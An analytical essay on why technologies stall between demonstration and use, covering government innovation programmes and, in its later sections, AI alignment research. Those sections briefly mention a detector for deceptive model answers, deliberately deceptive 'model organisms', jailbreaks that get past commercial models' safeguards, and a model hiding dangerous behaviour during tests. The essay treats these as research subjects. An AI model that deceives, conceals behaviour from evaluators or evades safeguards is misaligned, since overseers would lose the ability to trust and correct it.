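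The most persuasive comparison covers 507 firms that had applied to a Conventional competition before an Open one. Among them, winning an Open award raised the chance of a later defence contract by 15.1 percentage points, while Conventional awards had almost no effect. The effect of Open awards on venture capital was no longer significant after adjusting for the firms' characteristics. Openness seems to matter for military contracts and patents regardless of who applies, but the gain in venture capital may depend on attracting firms that investors already like. In a worst-case calculation, unmeasured differences between the firms could account for about half of the Open programme's advantage in contracts and venture capital.

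The matching money that the Air Force later added to Phase 2 can't be the whole explanation either, because Open awards increased winners' venture capital even in rounds without it. But Open winners also had to look for a user, and none of the three comparisons fully separates the effects of that task from those of the freedom to choose a topic.

The Air Force study seems to suggest that the military should specify less, while GAO's audit of the Rapid Innovation Program found that projects did better when the services had asked their acquisition offices what they needed. These findings may be compatible, because most Conventional topics came from the Air Force Research Laboratory, whose staff don't buy equipment for the forces. In both cases, projects did worse when researchers chose the topic and better when someone brought in a potential buyer early. That fits the handoff account and would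 explain how a three-month award for a report could achieve more than a research award three times as large.

Howell and colleagues also suggest that the first grant worked at the Department of Energy, but not in the Air Force's Conventional programme, because the energy topics were broader. But in her 2014 draft, Howell called the Energy Department's competitions "highly specific". Repeat winners may be a better explanation, because the grants do less for experienced winners, some of which depend largely on SBIR money. In 2019 about half of the Energy Department's winners had not won an award in the previous three years, compared with about a quarter at the Department of Defense.

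### State matching grants

Studies that compare firms miss any benefit to firms that never won a grant, such as those that build on a winner's ideas. The National Academies' *The Impact of the DOE SBIR/STTR Programs* describes a natural experiment that can detect this benefit. Some American states add their own money to any federal SBIR award that a local firm wins, without holding another competition. Lanahan and Feldman (2018) realised that these matching funds create differences in funding that have little to do with project quality.

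Myers and Lanahan (2020) applied the idea to Department of Energy awards from 2006 to 2017. They compared technology fields that had received the same amount of federal money but different amounts from the states, and counted the patents that followed in each field, whoever owned them. If two battery technologies each receive $1 million in federal awards, and one also gets $200,000 because its firms happen to be in a state that matches federal awards, any extra patents in that field are probably due to the state money.

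This is a cleaner test of extra funding than a comparison of Phase 2 winners and losers, but it provides little evidence about the middle stage in particular. The federal money in each field combines Phase 1 and Phase 2 awards, and a patent can come from either. More patents can even be a sign of work that is further from use. Lanahan and Armanios (2019), whose work the National Academies also summarise, found that firms with more Phase 1 awards produced more patents, but that these tended towards early research with possibly limited commercial potential.

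### From grant outcomes to working prototypes

None of these studies measured whether a firm built a prototype that worked in real conditions. Venture capital shows that an investor expects a profit, a defence contract shows that an office was willing to pay, and a patent shows that someone had an invention to protect. A company can have all three while its technology is still at TRL 4. A good prototype can also be used without any of them if, for instance, its maker sells it directly to a factory.

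The estimates are most reliable for firms near the cut-off. In both programmes the results were similar across the rankings, so stronger applicants probably benefited too. But a much larger programme would have to fund firms that now rank well below the cut-off, for which the estimates are less reliable. All the firms were small, and half of the Energy Department's applicants were about six years old or younger, so the results are a poor guide to a $50 million demonstration at a large company or to a university group without a firm.

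Existing methods could provide better evidence. The National Academies found that the Department of Energy had no systematic database for tracking the commercial results of each grant. TechLink's survey for the Pentagon asked companies directly whether the military was using their technology. An agency could learn whether its grants led to technology in use by asking that question of the firms just above and just below its cut-off, five or ten years after they applied.

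## Evaluations of institutions built to bridge the gap

Research grants to small firms supply little besides money. Other bridging programmes add engineers, test sites, expert project managers or a paying customer, so comparing programmes could show which of these resources projects had lacked. But few evaluations can separate the effect of a programme's support from the effect of selecting good projects, and the evidence is most limited for the most expensive prototypes.

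### Proof-of-concept grants from the European Research Council

The European Research Council (ERC) funds basic research across Europe. Since 2011, its Proof of Concept grants have offered holders of ERC research grants up to €150,000 over 18 months to explore a practical use for their results. Researchers can spend the money on a prototype, technical tests, patent advice, a market study or the first costs of a company. The grants do not extend to a full demonstration, so they support work leading up to the valley of death and perhaps its earliest stage.

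*The impact of public funding on science valorisation* (Munari and Toschi, 2021) compared 242 ERC grant holders with 204 rejected applicants. Both groups reported what their projects had led to by early 2017 in a survey for the ERC's executive agency. The last column shows the effect of a grant after Munari and Toschi tried to correct for the ERC choosing better projects.

| Outcome | Grant holders | Rejected applicants | Gap | Corrected estimate |
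|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence, new company, research contract or consulting | 46% | 14% | 32 points | 64 points |
| Licence or new company | 27% | 8% | 19 points | 40 points |
| Research contract or consulting | 33% | 11% | 22 points | 45 points |
| Any further funding | 39% | 21% | 18 points | 40 points |
| Further public funding | 34% | 15% | 19 points | 41 points |
| Further private funding | 15% | 5% | 10 points | 17 points, weakly significant |

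The correction uses instrumental variables, which are factors that affect who gets a grant but don't otherwise influence the outcome. Munari and Toschi used the scheme's annual budget, which doubled from €10 million in 2013 to €20 million in 2015, and whether the researcher had applied before, since practice helps people write a winning proposal.

The corrected estimates are implausibly large. If the ERC picks better projects, correcting for this should shrink the gap, but here the correction roughly doubles it. Every corrected estimate is also larger than the share of grant holders who reported the outcome. For example, only 27% had a licence or a company, so the grants can't have raised that share by an average of 40 points. The method measures the effect only on projects whose success in the competition depended on the budget or an earlier application, and these may have gained more than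 the rest.

A likelier explanation is that the method's assumptions fail. A researcher who applies a second time is probably more determined to see the idea used, with or without a grant. All applicants in a given year faced the same budget, so the budget should add little to a model that already adjusts for the year. For licences and new companies, one of the study's checks indicated a problem, although further tests did not trace it to either repeat applications or the budget.

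Munari and Toschi also used reviewers' scores for 119 proposals to compare projects on either side of the pass mark. They report similar results, but the sample is small for this method. The grants probably helped, but by less than the uncorrected gaps suggest. Many rejected applicants said they had stopped looking for a practical use after applying. The funding account predicts this, but the reviewers may also have been right to reject some of those ideas.

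Official claims for the scheme are harder to interpret. According to EU-Büro's *Mapping ERC Frontier Research*, which summarises an ERC report on 2014 to 2023, researchers with a Proof of Concept grant are five times as likely to file patents as other ERC grant holders. Most of those others probably never applied for one. In the scheme's first six years, only about 12% of eligible researchers applied, and those with something to patent had more reason to do so. The ERC also reports that the scheme's grant holders have attracted more than €200 million in later funding, but that total doesn't show how much they would have raised without the grant.

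### Project managers at ARPA-E

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which the US government set up in 2009, supplies expert managers as well as money. Its programme directors are technical specialists on short appointments. They choose the projects, follow them closely, and can change or end an award if the work goes badly. The agency also helps award recipients commercialise their work.

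*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) follows 25 start-ups that won ARPA-E awards in 2010 and compares them with three other groups of young clean-technology companies: rejected applicants that ARPA-E had publicly encouraged, start-ups with awards from the Energy Department's renewables and efficiency office, and more than a thousand others.

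The ARPA-E start-ups later filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 3.2 times. Start-ups funded by the renewables office had no such advantage, so money alone probably doesn't explain the difference. ARPA-E's managers may have improved the research, or they may simply have urged companies to file patents, which the agency likes to publicise.

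The ARPA-E winners had no clear advantage in business. About 52% raised venture capital after 2010, compared with 40% of the other clean-technology start-ups. After adjusting for the companies' earlier history, Goldstein and colleagues estimated that the winners raised between 0.7 and 5.1 times as much as similar companies, a range consistent with both no effect and a very large one. The winners were also no more likely to survive, be acquired or go public.

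The winners did much better than the rejected applicants, though. In the matched sample, rejected applicants raised about a tenth as much venture capital as other clean-technology start-ups. The study's estimates imply that winners raised about 18 times as much as rejected applicants. A single award is unlikely to explain such a wide gap, so ARPA-E probably chose companies that were already stronger. Before 2010, 56% of the winners had venture capital, compared with 18% of the rejected applicants. The analysis adjusts for this earlier funding, but not for anything else the programme directors saw in a proposal.

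Goldstein and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of the award from the effect of selection, but they offer a more favourable reading of the results. Companies that apply to ARPA-E may have riskier or more expensive technologies than most, and the award may have helped the winners catch up with ordinary clean-technology companies. Comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cut-off could test this, but ARPA-E's directors choose projects by their own judgement rather than from a ranked list.

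Whichever reading is right, the awards did not solve the problem of attracting private investment afterward. Investment firms told GAO that they generally did not fund unproven technologies, and one company's managers wanted a return of at least 20% a year. Goldstein and colleagues suggest adding demonstration funding, national laboratory support and government purchases. Government purchases would supply a customer, which ARPA-E itself does not.

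### Engineers and test sites at Fraunhofer

The Fraunhofer Society, Germany's largest public organisation for applied research, supplies engineers and equipment. According to the OECD, each of its institutes specialises in a sector or technology and manages its own budget. Companies commission and pay for many of the projects, so those projects have a user from the start.

The Royal Academy of Engineering describes a Fraunhofer centre where companies can try out factory technology at scale without interrupting their own production. This addresses managers' fear that an unproven part will stop the line. Britain's Catapult centres also provide large test facilities. The Academy calls such support scarce but valuable. It based this judgement on interviews with companies, not on a comparison with companies that had no access.

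*Do Companies Benefit from Public Research Organizations?* (Comin, Licht and colleagues, 2019) combines Fraunhofer's confidential project records with a long-running survey of German companies. It estimates that working with Fraunhofer added 18% to a company's sales and 12% to its productivity over 15 years, or roughly 1.1% and 0.8% a year.

Selection is a serious concern here too, because companies decide for themselves when to hire Fraunhofer. There is no lottery or cut-off to create a fair comparison, so the estimates depend on statistical adjustment. A company with a promising new product has more reason than most to pay for outside engineers, and would probably grow faster even without them. The effect was stronger for companies that worked with Fraunhofer more often. These companies may have learned to use its help better, or successful companies may have had more money for repeat projects.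 Torben Schubert, one of the study's four authors, also works at a Fraunhofer institute.

Some of the wider claims are hard to believe. Fraunhofer says that spending 1% more on its projects raises a company's sales growth by 1.3 percentage points. If that were true, a company with €10 million in sales could spend an extra €1,000 on a €100,000 project and gain €130,000 in sales. Comin and colleagues also calculate that doubling Fraunhofer's income from industry, an increase of €0.68 billion, would raise productivity across the German economy by 0.55%. In an economy of more than €3 trillion, that would be worth over €16 billion a year.

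Projects to create new technology had a stronger effect than projects to introduce existing technology. One might expect the opposite if companies mainly needed help with adoption. But a company that pays for a new technology has already agreed to receive it, so these projects may have avoided the handoff problem.

### Why large demonstrations are hard to stop

Large energy demonstrations are the hardest case for bridging programmes because a single project can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Private investors won't fully fund such projects, according to ITIF, but the federal government's record of choosing and managing them is poor.

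The best-known case against government demonstrations is *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen and Noll, 1991), named after the term for public spending that politicians direct to their own districts. The two economists and their collaborators studied six federal technology programmes. Cohen told Michaud, in the interview *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, that only NASA's communications satellites had been worth their cost. She considered solar cells a technical success and called the other four programmes failures.

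Cohen did not call a project a failure just because it never made money. A demonstration partly tests whether something works, and a disappointing result can still be useful. She criticised the government for continuing the four programmes after the results were clear.

Her main example was Clinch River, a demonstration nuclear reactor in Tennessee that would have produced more fuel than it used. In the 1960s planners expected demand for electricity to grow quickly, uranium to be scarce and conventional reactors to sell well. By 1975 none of these expectations still held. The government spent another eight years trying to build the reactor while its estimated cost kept rising. It also cut smaller research projects to pay for it, so the country lost knowledge that might have led to a better design.

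Contracts for Clinch River were spread across the country, which helps explain why the project lasted. Suppose a project needs another $1 billion and would bring the country only $400 million in benefits. Split evenly among 435 congressional districts, that is about $2.3 million in costs and $0.9 million in benefits for each. If 100 districts share the contracts equally, each of them also gets $10 million of work. Their representatives have a strong reason to defend the project, while the other 335 districts lose only about $1.4 million each if it continues.

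An earlier paper, *The Political Economy of Government Programs to Promote New Technology* (1983), adds that politicians have little reason to start such projects, because early research creates few jobs. Once a project exists, they gain by rushing through the research and starting construction. If the project stops making commercial sense, they can give it a new purpose. This supports the selection account, in that many demonstrations ought to stop, but government is bad at stopping them, so more money for the middle stage could prolong projects that should end.

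The argument rests on only six programmes, and critics of government spending have little reason to write books about successful ones. ITIF's *U.S. May Need New Agency to Bridge Gap Between Clean Energy R&D* (2017) reviewed demonstrations under President Obama and concluded that this pattern was not inevitable, though it remained a real danger for large projects. It also found that officials had sometimes scaled up unproven technologies too quickly or relied on optimistic assumptions about later investment.

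### Building in smaller steps

In *The valley of death, the technology pork barrel, and public support*, Nemet, Zipperer and Kraus (2018) asked how governments could support demonstrations without repeating these failures. They studied 511 large projects in nine areas, including wind power, nuclear power, steel, synthetic fuels and carbon capture. In slides on the work, *Public support for low-carbon demonstrations*, Nemet (2023) recommended building many projects of increasing size, one after another, so that each team can learn from the last.

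Smaller steps save money only if funders are willing to stop when one fails. Suppose a full-size plant costs $1 billion and has a 40% chance of working. If a $100 million plant could first show whether the design works, the average cost would fall to $500 million ($100 million + 0.4 × $1 billion) for the same chance of success. But if politicians insist on building the large plant even when the small one fails, the total cost rises to $1.1 billion.

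Nemet cites a follow-up study of carbon capture that also suggests caution about size. Each additional million tonnes of carbon dioxide in a plant's annual capacity was associated with a nearly 50% higher risk that its developers would cancel or suspend it. For example, a 20% risk would rise to nearly 30%. Size may not be the direct cause, because larger plants also need more money and may be more exposed to changes in the price of carbon.

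A project that tests well can still fail if its market changes. Synthetic fuel, for example, competes with oil, so a fall in the oil price can make a technically sound plant unprofitable. Nemet therefore recommends making future demand more secure, for instance through niche markets whose customers will pay more. He also found no sign that private partners took on a growing share of the cost as a technology matured. Their share seemed to fall, although the trend was not statistically significant.

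These 511 cases don't show whether public support worked, because Nemet and colleagues did not compare them with similar projects that governments declined to fund. Outsiders would struggle to make that comparison for recent American projects because, according to RFF's *Decisionmaking for Demonstration Projects*, the Energy Department discloses too little about how it chooses them.

### The cancellations of 2025 and 2026

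The United States has since cancelled many of its energy projects for reasons unrelated to test results. The Energy Department created an Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations in 2021 to manage large projects. In October 2025 the department ended 315 awards for 223 energy projects, worth $7.56 billion, according to PV Tech's *US court rules DOE cancellation of US$7.5 billion of clean energy grants* (2026). Some of the cancelled projects, including work on power grids, were not demonstrations.

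The department said it had reviewed each award and found that the projects did not meet its standards. The pattern of cuts suggests a political reason, since all 16 affected states had voted against President Trump in 2024. Newsmax's *Court Says WH Illegally Blocked Billions in Clean Energy Grants* (2026) reports that California's hydrogen hub lost up to $1.2 billion and a project in the Pacific Northwest up to $1 billion, while hydrogen projects in Texas and in West Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania survived.

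In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The ruling covered only seven grants worth about $27.5 million (News, *US judge blocks Trump move to cancel $27.5M in clean-energy grants*, 2026), though some headlines applied it to the whole $7.5 billion. In June a judge overturned the cancellation of funding for 11 projects worth $82.1 million (DiGangi, *Judge overturns DOE’s cancellation of $82.1M in clean energy grants*, 2026). Together the two rulings covered funding equal to less than 2% of the October cuts.

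By July the administration had acknowledged in court documents that it ended the grants "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state", according to ABC News' *Trump administration admits grants for clean energy were canceled based on politics* (2026). In September, Briseño reported in *GAO Says Energy Dept. Cut $9.1B In Projects Under Trump* (2026) that the department had cancelled a total of $9.1 billion in awards. The Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations was cut most deeply.

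Cohen and Noll warned that politicians would keep bad projects alive, but in this case they cancelled projects without regard to quality. Some of those projects may have deserved to end, but the cancellations are not evidence that they did. The cancellations also complicate the funding explanation, because a company that must spend its own money alongside a federal award now has to consider whether the award will survive an election. The same award may therefore attract less private investment than before.

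### Committed users and larger grants

The programmes with the clearest measured benefits gave small sums to people whom investors and customers knew little about. Howell found that a first SBIR grant helped young firms most. Munari and Toschi found larger effects for early-career researchers on consulting, research contracts and further funding, but not on licences or new companies. Both results support the funding account, but only for the early part of the gap.

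Studies of the same programme can seem to conflict when they use different comparison groups. In Goldstein and colleagues' data, SBIR winners patented at about half the rate of other clean-technology start-ups, but Howell found that winning a first SBIR grant increased patents. Howell compared winners with losers from the same competitions, while Goldstein and colleagues compared them with companies that were different from the start. Both findings can be true, because a grant can increase winners' patenting and still leave it below that of other start-ups.

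Most evidence that a committed user matters comes from programmes that also differed in other ways. Fraunhofer's industrial clients pay for their projects, but they choose when to take part. The Air Force's successful Open awards combined the search for a military partner with a free choice of topic. *Analysis of Federally Funded Demonstration Projects*, an older RAND study by Baer, Johnson and Merrow, concluded that new technologies spread because customers want them, and that large projects with heavy federal funding are especially prone to trouble. But government may pay the largest share when no customer is willing to contribute, so heavy funding could be a sign of a missing user rather than the cause of the trouble.

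Evidence on grant size is weaker still. Almost every ERC grant was €150,000, so Munari and Toschi could not test whether more money would have helped. Larger SBIR grants had less effect than small ones, but they also funded later work by a different group of firms. The evidence somewhat favours committed users but is inconclusive.

The ERC could test the effect of grant size without increasing its budget by randomly giving half its Proof of Concept winners €100,000 and the other half €200,000. It made 182 of these grants in the first round of 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *European Research Council backs 182 scientists to turn discoveries into products* (2026). If about 27% of projects normally lead to a licence or a company, the smallest difference the ERC could reliably detect would be about 18 percentage points with one round and about 8 points with five rounds combined. The ERC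 can't randomly assign users to projects, but it could randomly choose which projects get professional help finding a user.

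## Who can carry an alignment method beyond a small demonstration

Alignment methods pass through stages much like those of a physical technology. The laboratory stage is a toy demonstration on a small model or an artificial task. Next comes a test on a large model under realistic training. The last stage is production use, when a developer relies on the method to train, test or run a model that it offers to customers. Universities, non-profits, government institutes or frontier labs (companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that train the most capable models) could take on the middle stage.

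Suppose a team builds a detector that reads the activity inside a language model and flags deceptive answers. This example matches the TRL scale only roughly.

| Stage | What the team has | Where it has tried it | Nearest TRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy demonstration | A detector that spots false answers in a quiz | A small model that the team trained to lie | 3 to 4 |
| Middle stage | A detector that works alongside the developer's other safeguards | A large model with realistic training, on long and varied tasks | 5 to 7 |
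| Production use | A detector with staff who act on its warnings | A commercial model, on customers' requests | 8 to 9 |

A detector that does well in the quiz may be of little use in a product if deceptive answers are much rarer there. Suppose it catches 90% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a quiz where half the answers are deceptive, about 99% of its warnings will be right. In a product that gives ten million answers a day, 100 of them deceptive, it would raise about 100,000 false warnings and 90 correct ones each day. A developer that tried the detector and then dropped it would be doing what the selection account predicts.

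### Where the comparison is weak

Physical prototypes are expensive mainly because someone has to build them. A developer can copy working code for almost nothing, so the gap between demonstration and prototype should be easier to cross in alignment. But testing a method is still expensive, because it takes computing time on a large model and engineers who know the training system.

Frontier labs are the main users of alignment methods and also among their main developers. Each lab trains its own models and decides what goes into its products, so a method developed there may never have to pass between organisations. It can still stall between departments, as RISC did at IBM, but outsiders are less likely to hear about it.

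Alignment also has no separate market price, since customers pay for the whole model. A lab can earn back the cost of a method that makes its model more helpful, but it gains little from one that prevents harm to people who are not its customers. The value of such a method to society could therefore be far greater than its value to the lab, and sales figures would not reflect the difference.

Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the computing power used to train notable AI models has been doubling roughly every five months. At that rate it grows about 28-fold in two years, so a test that looked large when a doctoral student planned it may look small by the time it is published.

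Use in production is weaker proof that an alignment method works than a completed mission is for a space technology. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) points out that alignment researchers have to show that dangerous behaviour is absent, even under conditions they did not test. It adds that an advanced model might hide such behaviour during a test. A method could therefore be used in every commercial model and still fail in the rare case that matters most.

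### Universities

Academics can choose their own topics, but few have the computing power for the middle stage. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, for days at a time. Most respondents (85%) had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited respondents through word of mouth, social media and academic chat channels, so the sample may not be typical.

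Other evidence supports this. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Accepted papers from universities and companies together used a median of four GPUs. But only about one paper in six gave a number, and authors often told the team they had used more GPUs than their papers stated. An earlier survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), found that 88% of its academic and industrial participants had access to less than 10% of the GPUs, while 15 people had access to 86% of them.

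Four GPUs are enough for some tests but far too few for others. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long it would take to train Pythia, a family of research models, from scratch on four A100s, a GPU common in data centres. The version with one billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) would take 18 days, and the version with 6.9 billion 170 days. Training the larger model twice, with and without a new method, to compare the results would therefore take almost a year.

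Many alignment methods don't require training from scratch, because they change or inspect a finished model. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision. A university team with four 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs, which have 320 gigabytes of memory in total, could run this model, read its internal activity and adjust a small part of it. Retraining the whole model in the ordinary way would take more than 1,100 gigabytes. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the National Science Foundation (NSF), describes researchers who prototype on a single GPU and then move to a handful of shared machines with eight A100s each. Those machines could retrain the whole model if colleagues didn't need them at the same time.

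Money for larger tests is concentrated in a few places. According to Allen and Taufer, annual research spending at the 90th percentile of American doctoral computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year of a 2025 survey, while spending at the 25th percentile hardly changed. In fiscal 2025 the NSF made about 20% fewer new grants, although its budget was steady, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Universities tend to treat grants as a sign of excellence, so junior researchers have reason to choose topics that funders already like, and these rarely include repeating someone else's method on a larger model.

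Academics also lack access to commercial models. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), only the companies hold records of how users interact with a model, reports of safety incidents, the data used to refine the model, and internal test results. Outsiders can send requests to a commercial model, but the responses often reveal nothing about its internal workings. When companies partner with academics, they typically restrict access and require approval before publication.

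### Non-profits and government institutes

Non-profit research groups have no teaching duties and no product to protect. They can test commercial models from the outside, sometimes very effectively. Adam Gleave, who runs the non-profit FAR AI, said in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that his team had found universal jailbreaks (prompts that reliably get past a model's safeguards) for both Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 within a week or two of starting to test them. But installing a new safeguard takes much more access than finding a hole in one, so a non-profit has to persuade the developer to put its training method into a commercial model.

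Gleave wants researchers to aim for methods so good that developers adopt them out of self-interest. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that people prefer. "There's no law that says you have to use RLHF," he said, but a developer without it would be at a disadvantage. This standard would leave out methods that make a model safer but less useful, unless customers or regulators demanded them.

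Governments can supply computing power or test models themselves. The pilot of America's National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer, and in September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. The resource helps academics with the cost of a larger test but does not give them anyone to use the result. Institutes that test models for governments, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, have reason to find out how dangerous a new model is, but they do not sell models, so they too depend on a developer to put a method into production.

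### Frontier labs

Frontier labs have the computing power, the models and the engineers. Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from universities. Gleave put the cost of a training run at hundreds of millions of dollars. If a run costs $300 million and a middle-stage test takes 1% as much computing power, the test costs $3 million. Among leading research universities in the states that win the most federal science money, median spending on all computing research was $14.9 million in fiscal 2024, about five times the cost of that one test.

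A lab that can afford the test may still have little reason to run it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) considers three incentives: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and a more useful product. RLHF began as a safety technique and also makes products more useful. In research on "model organisms of misalignment", researchers deliberately build a simple model with a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, and check whether safety methods remove it. All three incentives are weak for this research. Publicity about it could alarm people and encourage new regulation. The research could also create a legal risk, because a court might be more likely to find a company negligent if the company already knew how its product could be unsafe.

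But researchers at Anthropic pioneered model organisms, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge. Their analysis left out the values of staff and managers, which this case suggests can matter. Incentives help predict what labs will do, but they are a poor substitute for evidence of labs' actual work.

### What companies and universities publish

Publication counts provide some of that evidence. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, with help from language models. For most comparisons, they credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors.

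| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers, unadjusted | 795 | 383 |
| All generative AI papers, adjusted for authorship | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Share on safety and reliability, adjusted | 12% | 16% |
| Citations to all generative AI papers, adjusted | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper, adjusted | 22 | 78 |

The universities wrote about two safety papers for every one from the companies, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. The true citation gap is probably wider, because the data seem to omit OpenAI's main paper on RLHF, which had about 13,000 citations. Companies may get more citations because their research is better, because it uses models that other people care about, or because they are famous.

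These figures can't show who does the middle stage, because Strauss and colleagues sorted research by whether it concerned a model before or after release. A toy demonstration and a test on a lab's largest model would both count as pre-release work. They found that companies increasingly concentrate on alignment and testing before release. They also found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-risk areas of use, such as medicine, persuasion and misinformation, but that finding concerns the last stage, when models are in use.

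They also found surprisingly few papers with authors from both groups. Researchers constantly move between universities and companies and take their methods with them, much as Ehlers hoped in 1998 that young scientists would. Counts of joint papers would miss these moves, so they may understate how often methods pass from universities to companies.

The number of early results has grown quickly. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify papers at ten leading conferences and found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Over the six years, 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics. Even if labs were as willing as before to run middle-stage tests, a larger share of papers would stop after publication unless capacity for those tests had also grown 38-fold.

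Independent checks of alignment papers may be rare. In a pilot study of ten such papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. With such a small sample, the true share of papers citing one could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified all the papers himself. The measure also puts new work at a disadvantage, because other teams usually can't replicate a result before it is published. Searching later papers for replications would be a fairer test.

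### The claim that nobody owns the middle stage

Together, these limits suggest a simple version of the handoff account, in which academics can't take a method to a large model and frontier labs have no reason to do it for them. Delaney and colleagues come close to saying this about particular topics. They reviewed 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% dealt with human feedback and 24% with interpretability (working out what the computations inside a model represent). They found one paper on model organisms, two on safety by design (building systems to be safe from the start, for instance with mathematical proofs) and none on the risks of AI systems interacting with one another. They warned that these three areas "may be slow to progress without funding or efforts from government", charities or academia.

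That claim is about neglected subjects, and a subject can be neglected at every stage. It also depends on the search, which missed some of DeepMind's work on interacting systems because, for example, the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords.

Strauss and colleagues make a similar claim about the period after release, arguing that the companies with the most data on AI systems in use are "the least incentivized to study resulting harms publicly". Allen and Taufer are more hopeful about the middle stage. They write that academics have often responded to limited resources by "developing ideas that later scale", which implies that someone scales them.

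Fairly strong evidence shows that most academics cannot run a realistic test on a model close to the frontier, while frontier labs can. It is much harder to establish whether anyone is responsible for running one. A lab might have a team that reads outside papers and tries the best ideas, or it might leave this to anyone with spare time, and neither publication counts nor GPU surveys would show which. GAO could trace the Pentagon's 52 Rapid Innovation projects because one programme had funded them all and each had named a possible user. An alignment paper usually names no user, so if nobody takes the method further, nobody has broken a commitment to do so.

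### Unpublished work inside the labs

The middle stage may look empty because labs do the work and keep it to themselves. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons a lab might not publish. A method that makes a model safer can also make it more capable, so publication could help competitors. Details of a safeguard could help people defeat it. Staff may also not want to spend weeks writing a paper about something that already works.

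Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the institutions they studied published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may be withholding research for competitive reasons, and that its move from pure research towards its Gemini products probably contributed. But *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) estimates that AI preprints with only industry authors rose by 105% in 2024 and another 20% in 2025. Both findings can be true, since thousands of smaller companies could publish more while a few leading labs published less. Neither trend is specific to safety research.

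Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and the tests they ran on it, so their count misses some public middle-stage work. If labs do much more of this work in private, the gap is smaller than it looks, but smaller developers can't adopt methods that labs keep private. That limitation matters more as the number of capable developers grows because, as Gleave notes, people who want to misuse AI will choose the least protected model.

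### Open-weight models

Outsiders may no longer need the labs for much of the middle stage, because they can work with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers can inspect these models' internal activity, retrain them, and remove safeguards to see what happens. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most widely used in foundation model papers. Gleave called capable open-weight models a big benefit for independent researchers, and said in late 2025 that the best of them trailed the leading commercial models but easily beat the best models of a year or two earlier.

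An outside team can therefore test a method on a model about as capable as a recent commercial one, but size is still a problem. Kimi K2, one of the models Gleave mentioned, has about a trillion parameters. Even at a reduced precision of one byte per parameter, it needs roughly 1,000 gigabytes, three times the memory of four large A100s. The team would also have only the finished model, usually without the developer's training data and code, so it could not easily find out whether the method still works when combined with the rest of a lab's training. It also would not have customers' requests to use for measuring false warnings.

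Even so, open-weight models weaken the claim that only a frontier lab can do the next test. A funder could also use them to test the selection account cheaply, by picking published toy demonstrations at random and having an independent team repeat each one on a large model. If most of the demonstrations failed, labs would have had good reason to ignore them.

### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

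The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks much of this work isn't worth developing beyond a small demonstration. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares the field to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park and looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argues that most researchers work on problems they can solve instead of the ones humanity must solve to survive.

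His main explanation is a selection effect. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months working on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob studies debate, a method in which AI systems argue and a human judges, and produces small but tangible results. Funders can see Bob's results but can't measure how much they help humanity, so Bob stays. As this repeats across the field, most of the people who remain are working on tractable problems, whether or not those problems matter.

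Wentworth adds that newcomers who do glimpse a hard problem tend to flinch away and find a reason to work on an easier version. He also thinks that lab leaders favour safety theories that let them keep racing. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and letting them form a community largely separate from the present one.

Unlike the usual selection account, this one places the mistake before any test, when the researcher chooses the problem. If this is right, a grant for more GPUs would fund a larger demonstration of a method that wouldn't help.

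Wentworth explains how a field could go wrong but does not prove that this one has. He mostly assumes that researchers have chosen the wrong problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the case. He also accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones, since the selection effect would be the same either way. Engineers in many fields have learned to solve hard problems by starting with easier versions, and a researcher who makes no progress may have chosen a problem that nobody can yet solve.

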